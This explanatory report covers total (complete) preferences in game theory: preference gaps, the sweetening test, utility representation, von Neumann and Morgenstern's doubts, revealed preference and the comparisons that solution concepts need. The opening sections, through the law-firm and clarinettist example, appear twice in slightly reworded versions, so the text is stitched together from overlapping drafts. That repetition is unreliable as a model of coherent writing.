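# Total preferences in game theory: what the assumption means, why it is made and what changes without it

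## What does it mean for preferences to be total?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each decision-maker depends on what the others do. The decision-makers, called players, may be people, firms or governments. A theorist describes such a situation by listing the players, what each can do, and how each ranks the possible results. Nearly all of the theory assumes that, for any two results, a player either prefers one or regards them as equally good. Preferences with this property are called total or, more often among economists, complete.

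The assumption is easy to overlook because the usual examples involve money, prison sentences or winning and losing, which most people have no trouble ranking. Other comparisons are harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has the example of a person who cannot say which would be worse, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

### The preference relation

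An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the players care about. An agent weakly prefers outcome x to outcome y, written x ≽ y, if the agent finds x at least as good as y. For any pair of outcomes, x ≽ y may or may not hold, and the same is true of y ≽ x, so there are four cases.

| x ≽ y | y ≽ x | The agent's attitude | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | fails | strictly prefers x to y | x ≻ y |
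| fails | holds | strictly prefers y to x | y ≻ x |
| holds | holds | is indifferent between x and y | x ∼ y |
| fails | fails | finds x and y incomparable | x ∥ y |

Preferences are total if, for all outcomes x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Totality rules out only the last row of the table. A pair of outcomes in that row is a preference gap.

Theorists usually impose two further conditions. A relation is reflexive if every outcome is at least as good as itself (x ≽ x for every x). It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a preorder, and a preorder that also compares every pair is a total preorder. Totality already implies reflexivity, since x and y in the definition may be the same outcome. In textbooks, "preference relation" without qualification nearly always means a total preorder.

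In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) introduce the idea through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives x and y, the respondent ticks one of three statements: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. Totality means that the form has no box for "I cannot say" and that the respondent may not skip a question.

How strong the assumption is depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that preferences are then automatically total, because a person who has to take one of two things will take one of them. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Totality is then a real restriction, because a person may have to choose without having reached such a judgement,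 as in the entry's example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Questions about preference gaps only make sense on this second reading.

### Ties, information and transitivity

Total preferences are often confused with total orders in mathematics, which normally forbid ties. In a total order, if x ≽ y and y ≽ x, then x and y must be the same thing. Total preferences allow any number of ties. For example, an agent who ranks a above b and c, is indifferent between b and c, and puts d last has total preferences over the four. Schulte (2010), in *Computational Game Theory*, uses "total" in this looser sense.

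Another is complete information, which in game theory means that the players know the game they are in, including one another's preferences. Totality is a property of the preferences themselves, so either assumption can fail without the other. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder may have a total ranking of the possible results without knowing what the other bidders would pay. Conversely, Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, study players whose preferences have gaps but are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the preferences, gaps included, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The standard way to model ignorance about other players is the Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. In a Bayesian game, a player assigns probabilities to the various preferences an opponent might have, and each of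 those possible preferences is usually total.

The distinction is less clear when the agent is the one who lacks information. Some gaps in the agent's preferences can be filled in only one way, because the agent has a full ranking but has not yet worked it out. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing to determine which, and some remain because the agent cannot weigh the advantages of one option against those of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts all of these as incompleteness. Ignorance about payoffs can also create a gap directly. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, describes a player who wants a high payoff and can choose left, which yields 0 or 5, or right, which yields 1, 2 or 3, with no probabilities given. Right has the better worst case and left has the better best case, so a player who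 cares about both and has no rule for trading one against the other cannot compare the two options.

The third is transitivity, which concerns how comparisons fit together rather than whether they exist. Two examples from Osborne and Rubinstein show that a preference can be transitive without being total, and total without being transitive. Suppose a parent counts x as at least as good as y only when every child does. The resulting relation is transitive, but it leaves a pair unranked whenever two children disagree about it. Now suppose a person ranks options by majority vote among three criteria, which order the options as a, b, c; as b, c, a; and as c, a, b. Two of the three criteria put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. Every pair has a winner, so the relation is total, but the rankings form a cycle, so it is not transitive.

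People's answers can also be total without being transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online that asked people to compare all 36 pairs of nine holiday packages. Anyone who answers every question produces a total relation, whether or not their actual preferences are total. Only 15% of the roughly 1,300 responses contained no violation of transitivity.

### Job A, job A+ and career B

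We will use one example from here on. Let A be a job at a law firm, A+ the same job with a $1,000 bonus, and B a career as a clarinettist. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B. In symbols, A+ ≻ A, while A ∥ B and A+ ∥ B. The two careers come from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

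If the agent prefers A+ to A and its preferences are transitive, it cannot be indifferent both between A and B and between A+ and B. Suppose that A ∼ B and A+ ∼ B. The first tie gives A ≽ B, and the second gives B ≽ A+, so A ≽ A+ by transitivity. The agent would then find the job without the bonus at least as good as the job with it, which contradicts A+ ≻ A.

If A ∼ B, then anything strictly better than A must also be strictly better than B, so adding the bonus should make the agent prefer the law. If it doesn't, A and B were not tied.

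We can therefore tell indifference from incomparability by slightly improving one of the two options and checking whether the agent now prefers it. The improvement is called a sweetening. Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Philosophers have since used it to argue about what rationality requires, but here we use it only to identify a gap in preferences.

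The test works in only one direction. Suppose an agent ranks one job above another only if it is at least as good in both pay and holiday, and better in one. For this agent, a job with $50,000 and 30 days off is incomparable to one with $50,500 and 25 days off. Adding $1,000 to the first job makes it better on both counts, so the agent now prefers it. A sweetening can therefore produce a preference whether the options were tied or incomparable, and only its failure to do so distinguishes the two cases.

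The test also assumes transitivity, as Raleigh stresses in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. Someone who wants to keep totality can reject transitivity instead. If preferences are total, an agent who prefers neither A nor B must be indifferent between them, and the same holds for A+ and B. But the agent prefers A+ to A, so transitivity fails. I think Raleigh is right about the logic.

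## What does it mean for preferences to be total?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers, called players, act and the result for each depends on what the others do. Players may be people, firms or governments. To describe such a situation, a theorist lists the players, what each can do, and how each ranks the possible results. Nearly all of the theory assumes that, for any two results, a player either prefers one or regards them as equally good. Preferences with this property are called total or, more often among economists, complete.

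The assumption is easy to overlook because the usual examples involve money, prison sentences or winning and losing, which most people can readily rank. Other outcomes are harder to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

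### The preference relation

An outcome describes how things turn out, including everything the players care about. The basic notion is weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that the agent finds outcome x at least as good as outcome y. For any two outcomes x and y, x ≽ y either holds or fails, and so does y ≽ x, so there are four cases.

| x ≽ y | y ≽ x | The agent's attitude | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
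| holds | fails | strictly prefers x to y | x ≻ y |
| fails | holds | strictly prefers y to x | y ≻ x |
| holds | holds | is indifferent between x and y | x ∼ y |
| fails | fails | finds x and y incomparable | x ∥ y |

Preferences are total if, for all outcomes x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. This rules out only the last row of the table, where neither holds. A pair of outcomes in that row is called a preference gap.

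Theorists usually also require preferences to be reflexive and transitive. A relation is reflexive if every outcome is at least as good as itself (x ≽ x for every x), and transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a preorder, and a preorder that also compares every pair of outcomes is a total preorder. Totality already implies reflexivity, since x and y in the definition of totality may be the same outcome. When economists write "preference relation" without qualification, they nearly always mean a total preorder.

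*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) introduces the idea through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives x and y, the respondent picks one of three statements: "I prefer x", "I prefer y", or "I regard them as equally desirable". Totality means that the respondent must answer every question and can't answer "I cannot say".

How strong the assumption is depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices. Preferences are then automatically total, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes, because a person who has to take one of two things will take one of them. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Totality is then a real restriction, because a person may have to choose without having reached such a judgement, which leaves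 a preference gap. The entry's example is a comparison between two more people becoming literate and two more people reaching the age of sixty.

### Ties, information and transitivity

Total preferences allow any number of ties. They are easy to confuse with total orders in mathematics, which normally forbid ties by requiring that x and y be the same thing whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ x. For example, an agent who ranks a first and d last, and is indifferent between b and c, has total preferences over the four. Schulte (2010), in *Computational Game Theory*, uses "total" in this looser sense.

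Economists call total preferences "complete", which can also lead to confusion with complete information. A game has complete information when the players know the game they are in, including one another's preferences. Either property can fail without the other. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder may have a total ranking of the possible results without knowing what the other bidders would pay. Conversely, *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) studies players whose preferences have gaps and assumes that those preferences are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

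The standard way to model ignorance about other players is the Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. A player in such a game assigns probabilities to the various preferences an opponent might have. *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences* (Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen, 2015) distinguishes its subject from this kind of ignorance. The gaps it studies are in the players' preferences themselves, not just in what an outside observer knows about them.

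The distinction is less sharp when the agent is the one who lacks information. Sometimes the agent has a full ranking but has not yet worked it out, so the gap in their preferences can be filled in only one way. Other gaps could be filled in several ways, and nothing determines which. Some are never filled, because the agent cannot weigh the advantages of one option against those of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts all three cases as incompleteness.

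A player who is uncertain about payoffs may also be unable to compare two options. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, describes a player who wants a high payoff and can go left or right. Going left yields 0 or 5 and going right yields 1, 2 or 3, with no probabilities given. Right has the better worst case, but left has the better best case. A player who cares about both cases, and has no rule for trading one against the other, cannot compare left and right.

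Totality requires every two options to be comparable. It neither implies transitivity, which concerns how comparisons fit together, nor follows from it, as two examples from Osborne and Rubinstein show. If a parent counts x as at least as good as y only when every one of the children does, the resulting relation is transitive, but it leaves x and y unranked when one child prefers x and another prefers y. The second example is a person who ranks options by majority vote among three criteria, which order the options from best to worst as a, b, c; as b, c, a; and as c, a, b. Two of the three criteria put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. The relation is total because it ranks every pair, but this cycle means it is not transitive.

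Real answers can also be total without being transitive. Anyone who fills in every line of a form with no "cannot say" box produces a total relation, whatever they actually think. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages, and only 15% of the roughly 1,300 responses contained no violation of transitivity.

### Job A, job A+ and career B

Let A be a post at a law firm, A+ the same post with a bonus of $1,000, and B a career as a clarinettist. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A. The agent has no preference between A and B but does not regard them as equally good, and the same is true of A+ and B. In symbols, A+ ≻ A, A ∥ B and A+ ∥ B. The two careers come from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

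An agent with transitive preferences who prefers A+ to A cannot be indifferent both between A and B and between A+ and B. If A ∼ B and A+ ∼ B, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+, so A ≽ A+ by transitivity. The agent would then find the job without the bonus at least as good as the job with it, which contradicts A+ ≻ A.

If A ∼ B, then anything strictly better than A must also be strictly better than B, so the bonus should make the agent prefer the law. If it does not, A and B were not equally good.

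We can therefore tell indifference from incomparability by slightly improving one of the two options and seeing whether the agent now prefers it. Philosophers call the improvement a sweetening and have used it to argue about what rationality requires, but the test is older than most of that debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

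The test is informative only when the sweetening fails to produce a preference, because a sweetening can produce one whether the agent started with a gap or a tie. An agent might prefer one job to another exactly when it is at least as good in both pay and holiday, and better in one of them. A job with $50,000 and 30 days off is then incomparable to one with $50,500 and 25 days off. Raising the pay of the first job by $1,000 makes it better on both counts, so the agent now prefers it.

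The small-improvement argument also relies on transitivity. Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone determined to keep totality can reject transitivity instead. If the agent prefers neither A nor B, totality implies that they are equally good. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so transitivity fails. This reasoning is valid, and the agent's attitudes to the three jobs do not by themselves settle whether to give up totality or transitivity.

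Indifference is not always transitive. In a standard example, there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent at every step and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. The agent notices and wants the bonus in A+, unlike a single grain of sugar, which rules out the most obvious way the test could mislead. The test might still mislead if a person's sense of how the law compares with music is as coarse as their sense of taste. If preferences are transitive, as they are in any preorder, the pattern can only be a gap.

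### Maximal and greatest options

In ordinary speech, an agent who chooses well takes the best available option, but "best" can mean either maximal or greatest. An option x is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no available option to it (there is no available y with y ≻ x). It is greatest if it is at least as good as every available option (x ≽ y for every available y).

A greatest option is always maximal. If preferences are total, a maximal option is also greatest, because x ≽ y whenever y ≻ x is false. Economists who assume totality therefore don't need two words, and Osborne and Rubinstein use "maximal" for what this report calls a greatest option.

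If the agent is offered A+, A and B together, A+ and B are maximal, but A is not, since A+ is better. No option is greatest, because A+ is not at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A+. If preferences are transitive, a finite set of options always contains a maximal option, though it may not contain a greatest one. An agent that starts from any option and keeps moving to a strictly better one must eventually reach a maximal option, because the set is finite and transitivity prevents the agent from going in a circle.

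Ties also produce several maximal options, but ties and gaps differ when the menu changes. If the agent can have only A or B, both are maximal whether it is indifferent or has a gap between them. Once A+ is added, neither A nor B is maximal for an indifferent agent, but B is still maximal for the agent with the gap.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game in strategic form consists of a set of players and, for each player i, a set Sᵢ of strategies and a preference relation ≽ᵢ. Each player picks a strategy without knowing what the others have picked. A strategy profile s = (s₁, …, sₙ) lists one strategy for each player, and s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. The relation ≽ᵢ ranks whole profiles, not just i's own strategies, because the other players' choices also matter to i.

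A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player has a strictly preferred deviation. Formally, s* is an equilibrium if no player i has a strategy sᵢ such that (sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≻ᵢ s*. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) describes the most familiar example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects can each stay quiet or inform on the other. From best to worst, the outcomes for each suspect are being the only informer, both staying quiet, both informing, and being the only one who stays quiet. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by informing, so the only equilibrium is for both to inform.

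Osborne defines equilibrium slightly differently, requiring that s* ≽ᵢ (sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and strategy sᵢ. Each player's strategy must therefore be a greatest response to the others' strategies, whereas the earlier definition required only a maximal one. The two definitions give the same equilibria when preferences are total, but they can differ when a player does not rank some outcomes against each other.

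Suppose an applicant chooses between the law firm and the orchestra, while the firm decides whether its offer includes the bonus. The applicant ends up at the law firm with the bonus, at the law firm without it, or at the orchestra.

| | Firm offers bonus | Firm offers no bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant joins firm | A+ | A |
| Applicant joins orchestra | B | B |

The firm has total preferences. It would rather hire without the bonus than with it, and it does not care what it offered to someone who went elsewhere. If an equilibrium is a profile with no strictly preferred deviation, this game has three. In one, the applicant joins the firm without a bonus. In the other two, the applicant joins the orchestra, and the firm either offers the bonus or doesn't. Joining the firm with a bonus is not an equilibrium, because the firm would withdraw the bonus. If an equilibrium requires greatest responses,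 the game has none, because neither job is at least as good as the other for the applicant, with or without the bonus. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues use the first definition, which is the natural one for players with gaps in their preferences.

Kokkala and colleagues, following the economist Sophie Bade, describe each player by the strict relation ≻ᵢ alone. This relation does not show whether a player is indifferent between two outcomes or cannot compare them, because in both cases the player strictly prefers neither. Finding equilibria does not require this distinction.

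### Outcomes, lotteries and strategy profiles

A theorist can assume that preferences are total over outcomes, strategy profiles, or lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). How strong the assumption is depends on which of these it covers.

In Le Roux's account, each profile leads to an outcome, and a player prefers one profile to another exactly when they prefer its outcome. If preferences over outcomes are total and every profile has a certain result, preferences over profiles are total as well. Equilibrium doesn't require this, because it depends only on how each player compares profiles that differ only in that player's strategy. The applicant above has to compare A+ with B and A with B, but never A+ with A, because the firm decides the bonus. If no player can move between two profiles on their own, being unable to compare them doesn't affect the equilibria. Cerboni Baiardi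 and colleagues use this fact in their method.

A player who picks a strategy at random, with probabilities the player chooses, is using a mixed strategy, and that player's opponents face a lottery. Osborne explains that to analyse these games, a theorist has to specify how players rank lotteries over profiles.

If preferences are total over lotteries, they are also total over outcomes, because getting an outcome for certain is a lottery that gives it probability 1. But preferences can be total over outcomes without being total over lotteries. For example, someone may prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and still be unable to compare Bangkok for certain with a lottery that gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam.

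Kokkala and colleagues argue that if players cannot rank all the outcomes, a theorist cannot reasonably assume they have any preferences over lotteries, and they build their theory without probabilities. That seems too strict, because an agent who finds A and B incomparable can still sensibly prefer an even chance of A+ (A plus a bonus) or B to an even chance of A or B. The two lotteries differ only in the bonus.

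## Why does game theory assume total preferences?

Game theorists took the assumption from economics. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded the subject, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made totality the first of their axioms of utility, though they conceded in the same chapter that it was open to doubt. Theorists have since also used it to write down payoffs, interpret choices and define equilibrium.

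### The axiom and its authors' doubts

Through most of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that everyone in the economy wants only money. Anyone who wants only money can rank any two sums of it, so the question of whether preferences are total does not come up. They call this standpoint "mainly opportunistic", because their subject was how people's interests interact rather than how to measure what people want.

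In the first chapter, von Neumann and Morgenstern explain how to use utilities instead of money. They start from a person who, for any two imagined events, has a clear intuition about which is preferable. Their axiom 3:A:a rules out preference gaps by requiring that exactly one of three relations hold between any two utilities u and v: u = v, u > v or v > u. Here u and v stand for utilities, not events, so two equally good events have the same utility, u = v.

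Von Neumann and Morgenstern twice question whether preferences are total. In section 3.3.4 they write that it may be more realistic to allow for a person who can say neither which of two alternatives is preferable nor that the two are equally desirable. Whether individuals and organisations are really like this is, they say, "a question of fact" that deserves further study. In section 3.7.2 they compare the two ideas on which their axioms rest. They see little to object to in combining events with probabilities, since anyone who can imagine two situations can also imagine a gamble between them. They find it more questionable that a person can always rank the two situations.

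Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the axiom that preferences are total mainly because their critics needed it too. Many economists then thought that numerical utility assumed too much, and instead used indifference curves, which join bundles of goods that a consumer considers equally good. If the consumer cannot compare some bundles, the curves no longer sort every bundle into better, worse and equal. If the consumer can compare all bundles, extending those comparisons to gambles is enough to produce numerical utility, and the curves are unnecessary. This is a good answer to economists who use indifference curves, but it is not evidence that anyone's preferences are total.

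Von Neumann and Morgenstern also saw that a mathematical theory is still possible if "one and only one" in the axiom becomes "at most one" and some of the other axioms change to match. It leads to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", in which several numbers describe each event instead of one. They thought this theory more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it. Robert Aumann published a utility theory without the axiom in 1962.

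Von Neumann and Morgenstern anticipated the objection that ordinary people do not measure their utilities and live in "considerable haziness" about them. They replied that people's sense of heat is also hazy, yet physicists learned to measure heat. The analogy works only if there is something definite to measure. Two objects have temperatures whether or not anyone can feel the difference, but in utility theory the measurement is the person's own comparison of the options. If the person has not made that comparison, a better instrument would not help.

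### One number per outcome

A payoff matrix usually contains one number per player in each cell. Each number is a value of that player's utility function, which assigns a real number u(x) to each outcome x so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. The function is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, so that 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0 describe the same ranking.

On a finite set of outcomes, an ordinal utility function u exists if and only if the preferences form a total preorder. If u exists, then for any outcomes x and y, u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), so x ≽ y or y ≽ x. The order of the real numbers is also transitive, so ≽ is too.

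Conversely, suppose ≽ is a total preorder, and let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, including x itself.

- If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. Hence u(x) ≥ u(y).
- If x ≽ y fails, then y ≻ x by totality. By transitivity, y is at least as good as everything in x's count, and it is also at least as good as itself, which x is not. Hence u(y) > u(x).

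This construction fails if the agent's preferences have even one gap. In the example of the law firm and the orchestra, the count is 2 for A+ (which is at least as good as itself and A) and 1 for both A and B. Those numbers wrongly imply that the agent prefers A+ to B and is indifferent between A and B. No other numbers would work, because B's number must be larger than, smaller than or equal to A+'s, and each would imply a preference or an indifference that the agent doesn't have.

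Infinite sets need a further condition, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Utility theory* notes. For example, someone might rank bundles by the quantity of one good and look at a second good only to break ties. These preferences are total, but if both quantities can vary continuously, no utility function represents them. The first half of the proof also holds for infinite sets, so any preferences that a utility function represents are total.

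A theorist who fills in a payoff matrix with numbers has therefore already assumed that preferences are total. This probably explains much of the assumption's popularity, but it is a weak justification. A matrix can list outcomes instead, like the earlier one for the applicant and the law firm, and the theorist can describe the players' preferences separately. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2026) defines games by preference relations that need not have a utility function, but still assumes that they are complete and transitive.

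### Measuring utility with gambles

An ordinal ranking is not enough once players choose at random, because a player then has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure the size of a preference by offering gambles. In one of their examples, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Let the utility of tea be 1 and that of milk be 0. The person chooses between a cup of coffee and a glass that contains tea with probability α and milk otherwise. The utility of coffee is the value of α at which the person is indifferent. If that value is 0.6, the preference for coffee over milk (0.6) is larger than the preference for tea over coffee (0.4).

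The method requires exactly one such value. When α is close to 0 the person prefers the coffee, and when it is close to 1 the person prefers the glass. Totality implies that at every value in between the person either prefers one of the two or is indifferent. The axioms also include a continuity condition, under which a small enough change in the probability never reverses a strict preference. The person therefore cannot switch from the coffee to the glass without being indifferent at some value in between. The person is indifferent at only one value, because any further increase in the chance of tea makes the glass strictly better.

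Without totality, there may be no such value. Suppose the person prefers the coffee when α is below 0.4, prefers the glass when α is above 0.7, and has no preference in between. The sweetening test shows that the person is not indifferent at 0.5, because raising the chance of tea to 0.55 improves the glass but does not make the person prefer it. Every number from 0.4 to 0.7 fits the person's answers equally well, so the method does not give coffee a utility.

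Von Neumann and Morgenstern overlook this possibility in a footnote with a similar example. A person chooses between one unit of a good for certain and a gamble on two units or nothing. If the person "cannot state a preference", von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probability in the gamble as the exact ratio of the two utilities. That is correct when preferences are total, because a person without a preference must then be indifferent. The same rule would give the coffee drinker a different utility for each probability the theorist tried.

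Results about expected payoffs depend on this kind of measurement, so in their usual form they require total preferences over lotteries. The argument does not justify this assumption for the many games that have neither random moves nor mixed strategies.

### Forced choices

Economists who identify preferences with choices, an approach called revealed preference, can defend totality as a fact about behaviour. *Revealed-Preference Theory* (Hausman, 2012) quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who write that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) calls totality "almost a truism" on this reading.

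MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* gives a standard theorem that a person's choices among finitely many options fit some total preorder exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if two menus both contain x and y, and the person would choose x from the first and y from the second, then they would also be willing to choose x from the second. The proof defines x ≽ y to mean that the person would choose x from the menu {x, y}. This relation is total because the theorist assumes that the person chooses something from every menu, so the person's behaviour affects only whether the relation is transitive.

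Gilboa and colleagues point out that totality still has some content on this view, because it implies that the person will make the same choice again under the same conditions. But no single choice between two options can refute it, whereas someone who has already chosen x over y and y over z can violate transitivity by choosing z over x.

A single choice also cannot confirm totality. An agent who turns down the law firm for the orchestra may prefer the orchestra, be indifferent, or have been unable to compare the two and picked one because the offers were about to expire. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) calls it "clearly illegitimate" to infer complete preferences from forced choices when the agent's preferences permit more than one option. If someone takes a banana when an apple is available, we can infer that their preferences allowed the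 banana but not that they ruled out the apple. According to *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler 2009), a one-shot choice cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness, but sequences of trades can.

The theorem also assumes we know every option the person would be willing to choose from each menu. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* object that we see only the one option the person takes.

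Treating every choice as a preference can also make an agent who lacks a preference between some options look intransitive. Suppose that the agent picks A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday, and always takes A+ over A. A theorist who reads all three choices as preferences gets a relation that is total but cyclic.

Gilboa and colleagues accept that a decision will eventually be made, so they give the decision-maker two preference relations. One contains the comparisons she could defend to other people, and it may have gaps. The other is total and covers the choices that nobody could convince her were wrong. They compare the first to criminal law, where a court that cannot establish guilt acquits by default, and the second to civil law, where the court has no obvious default and must still decide between two parties. A theorist who wants to predict behaviour needs something like the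 second relation, but this does not imply that the first is total.

#### Choices inside a game

The revealed-preference defence is weaker still in game theory, because players never get to choose between most pairs of outcomes. The game theorist Ken Binmore defines one payoff as larger than another if the player chooses the first when the second is available. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that no player faces such a choice among all of a game's outcomes. Lehtinen uses an example from Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she accepts or refuses. The game gives Darcy a payoff for each answer, but he cannot choose between the two answers, even in an experiment, because Elizabeth makes that choice. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists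 should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

Binmore can reply that payoffs describe what a player would choose if someone offered the outcomes directly. Lehtinen accepts this reading but notes, following Hausman, that it gives up the aim of relying only on what can be observed. The reading also does little to justify assuming that preferences are total. If Darcy has no view about two outcomes, there may be no fact about which he would choose, or he might pick one without preferring it.

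Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, studies what an observer could learn by watching the same people play many games, if they always play Nash equilibria. Suppose two players have three strategies each and the observer sees them play the top-left cell. The row player must find that cell at least as good as the other two in its column, which settles two comparisons out of 36 possible pairs of cells. The observer also learns that the cells the players would not play are not equilibria. At least one player would gain by deviating from each of these cells, but the observer can't tell which player. Galambos still looks for total preferences that fit the observations, and gets them by extending the revealed comparisons to a ranking of every pair, so most of the ranking comes from the theorist rather than the players' behaviour.

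### Best replies

Totality also simplifies the idea of a best reply. A player with finitely many strategies and total, transitive preferences always has a greatest reply to what the others do. Any two greatest replies x and y are equally good, since x ≽ y and y ≽ x.

Without total preferences, a menu may have no greatest option. Bradley proves that every non-empty menu from a finite set has a greatest option exactly when preferences are total and contain no cycles of strict preference.

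Von Neumann and Morgenstern use similar reasoning against maximising two things at once. They argue that a firm that wants to maximise both prices and turnover has no coherent aim unless it ranks the two goals or takes a weighted average, because the plan that maximises one will not usually maximise the other. This is right if the firm wants a greatest plan. But the firm can still reject any plan if another offers both higher prices and higher turnover, and choose among those that remain. These are its maximal plans, and a finite menu always contains at least one.

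The more serious loss is that maximal replies may not be equally good. With total preferences, every best reply has the same value, so a theorist can speak of the value of replying well. Someone solving a game backwards from the end uses this to replace a final decision with its value. Theorists also rely on it when they find a mixed-strategy equilibrium in the usual way, by looking for probabilities that make several of a player's strategies equally good. The applicant who is offered a bonus has two maximal replies, A+ and B, with no single value that both share.

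### Which comparisons does each solution concept use?

Pure-strategy Nash equilibrium requires few of the comparisons that totality provides, because each player compares only profiles that differ only in that player's own strategy. A game with two players and two strategies each has four profiles, and so six pairs of profiles to compare. The row player needs only two of these comparisons, top against bottom in the left column and top against bottom in the right.

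More generally, if a player has m strategies and the others can combine theirs in k ways, the player needs to compare only (m − 1)/(mk − 1) of all pairs of outcomes. This share is a quarter for two players with three strategies each, and one in 1,023 for ten players with two strategies each.

Crescenzi's characterisation of Nash equilibrium also shows how little it uses. Within suitable classes of games, Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that meets four conditions:

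- Any profile of dominant strategies is a solution. (A dominant strategy is a greatest reply to everything the others might do.)
- Removing strictly dominated strategies does not change the solutions.
- A solution remains one if the game shrinks but still contains it.
- A profile that solves two games also solves the game formed by merging them.

These conditions compare profiles only when the other players' strategies are the same. The proof uses totality only once, to infer that a player who does not find a profile at least as good as some deviation strictly prefers the deviation. So it would be enough for each player's preferences to be total and transitive among that player's own deviations.

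Backward induction uses the same kind of comparison at every decision point, including those the players never reach. In a game Lehtinen describes, player 1 goes left or right and player 2 then moves. After left, player 2 chooses between payoffs of (2, 4) and (0, 3), with player 1's payoff first. After right, the choice is between (3, 2) and (0, 3). Player 2 would choose (2, 4) after left and (0, 3) after right, so player 1 goes left. Player 1 likes (3, 2) best but never needs to compare it with (2, 4).

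With mixed strategies, players need to know more than which option is better against each of the opponent's strategies. Suppose that top is better for the row player in the left column and bottom is better in the right. If the column player randomises, the row player has to compare the size of the gain from top in the left column with the size of the loss in the right. John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies therefore relies on preferences over lotteries. Some comparisons between outcomes are still irrelevant. For example, adding 10 to both of the row player's payoffs in the left column can change which outcomes that player likes best, but it does not change the equilibria. In its usual form, rationalizability, which concerns the strategies that are best replies to some reasonable belief about the other players, also requires a ranking of lotteries.

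A player who uses minimax reasoning in a zero-sum game compares the worst outcome of one strategy with the worst outcome of another. The opponent may need different strategies to bring about these outcomes, so the player has to compare outcomes even when they couldn't get from one to the other by changing only their own strategy.

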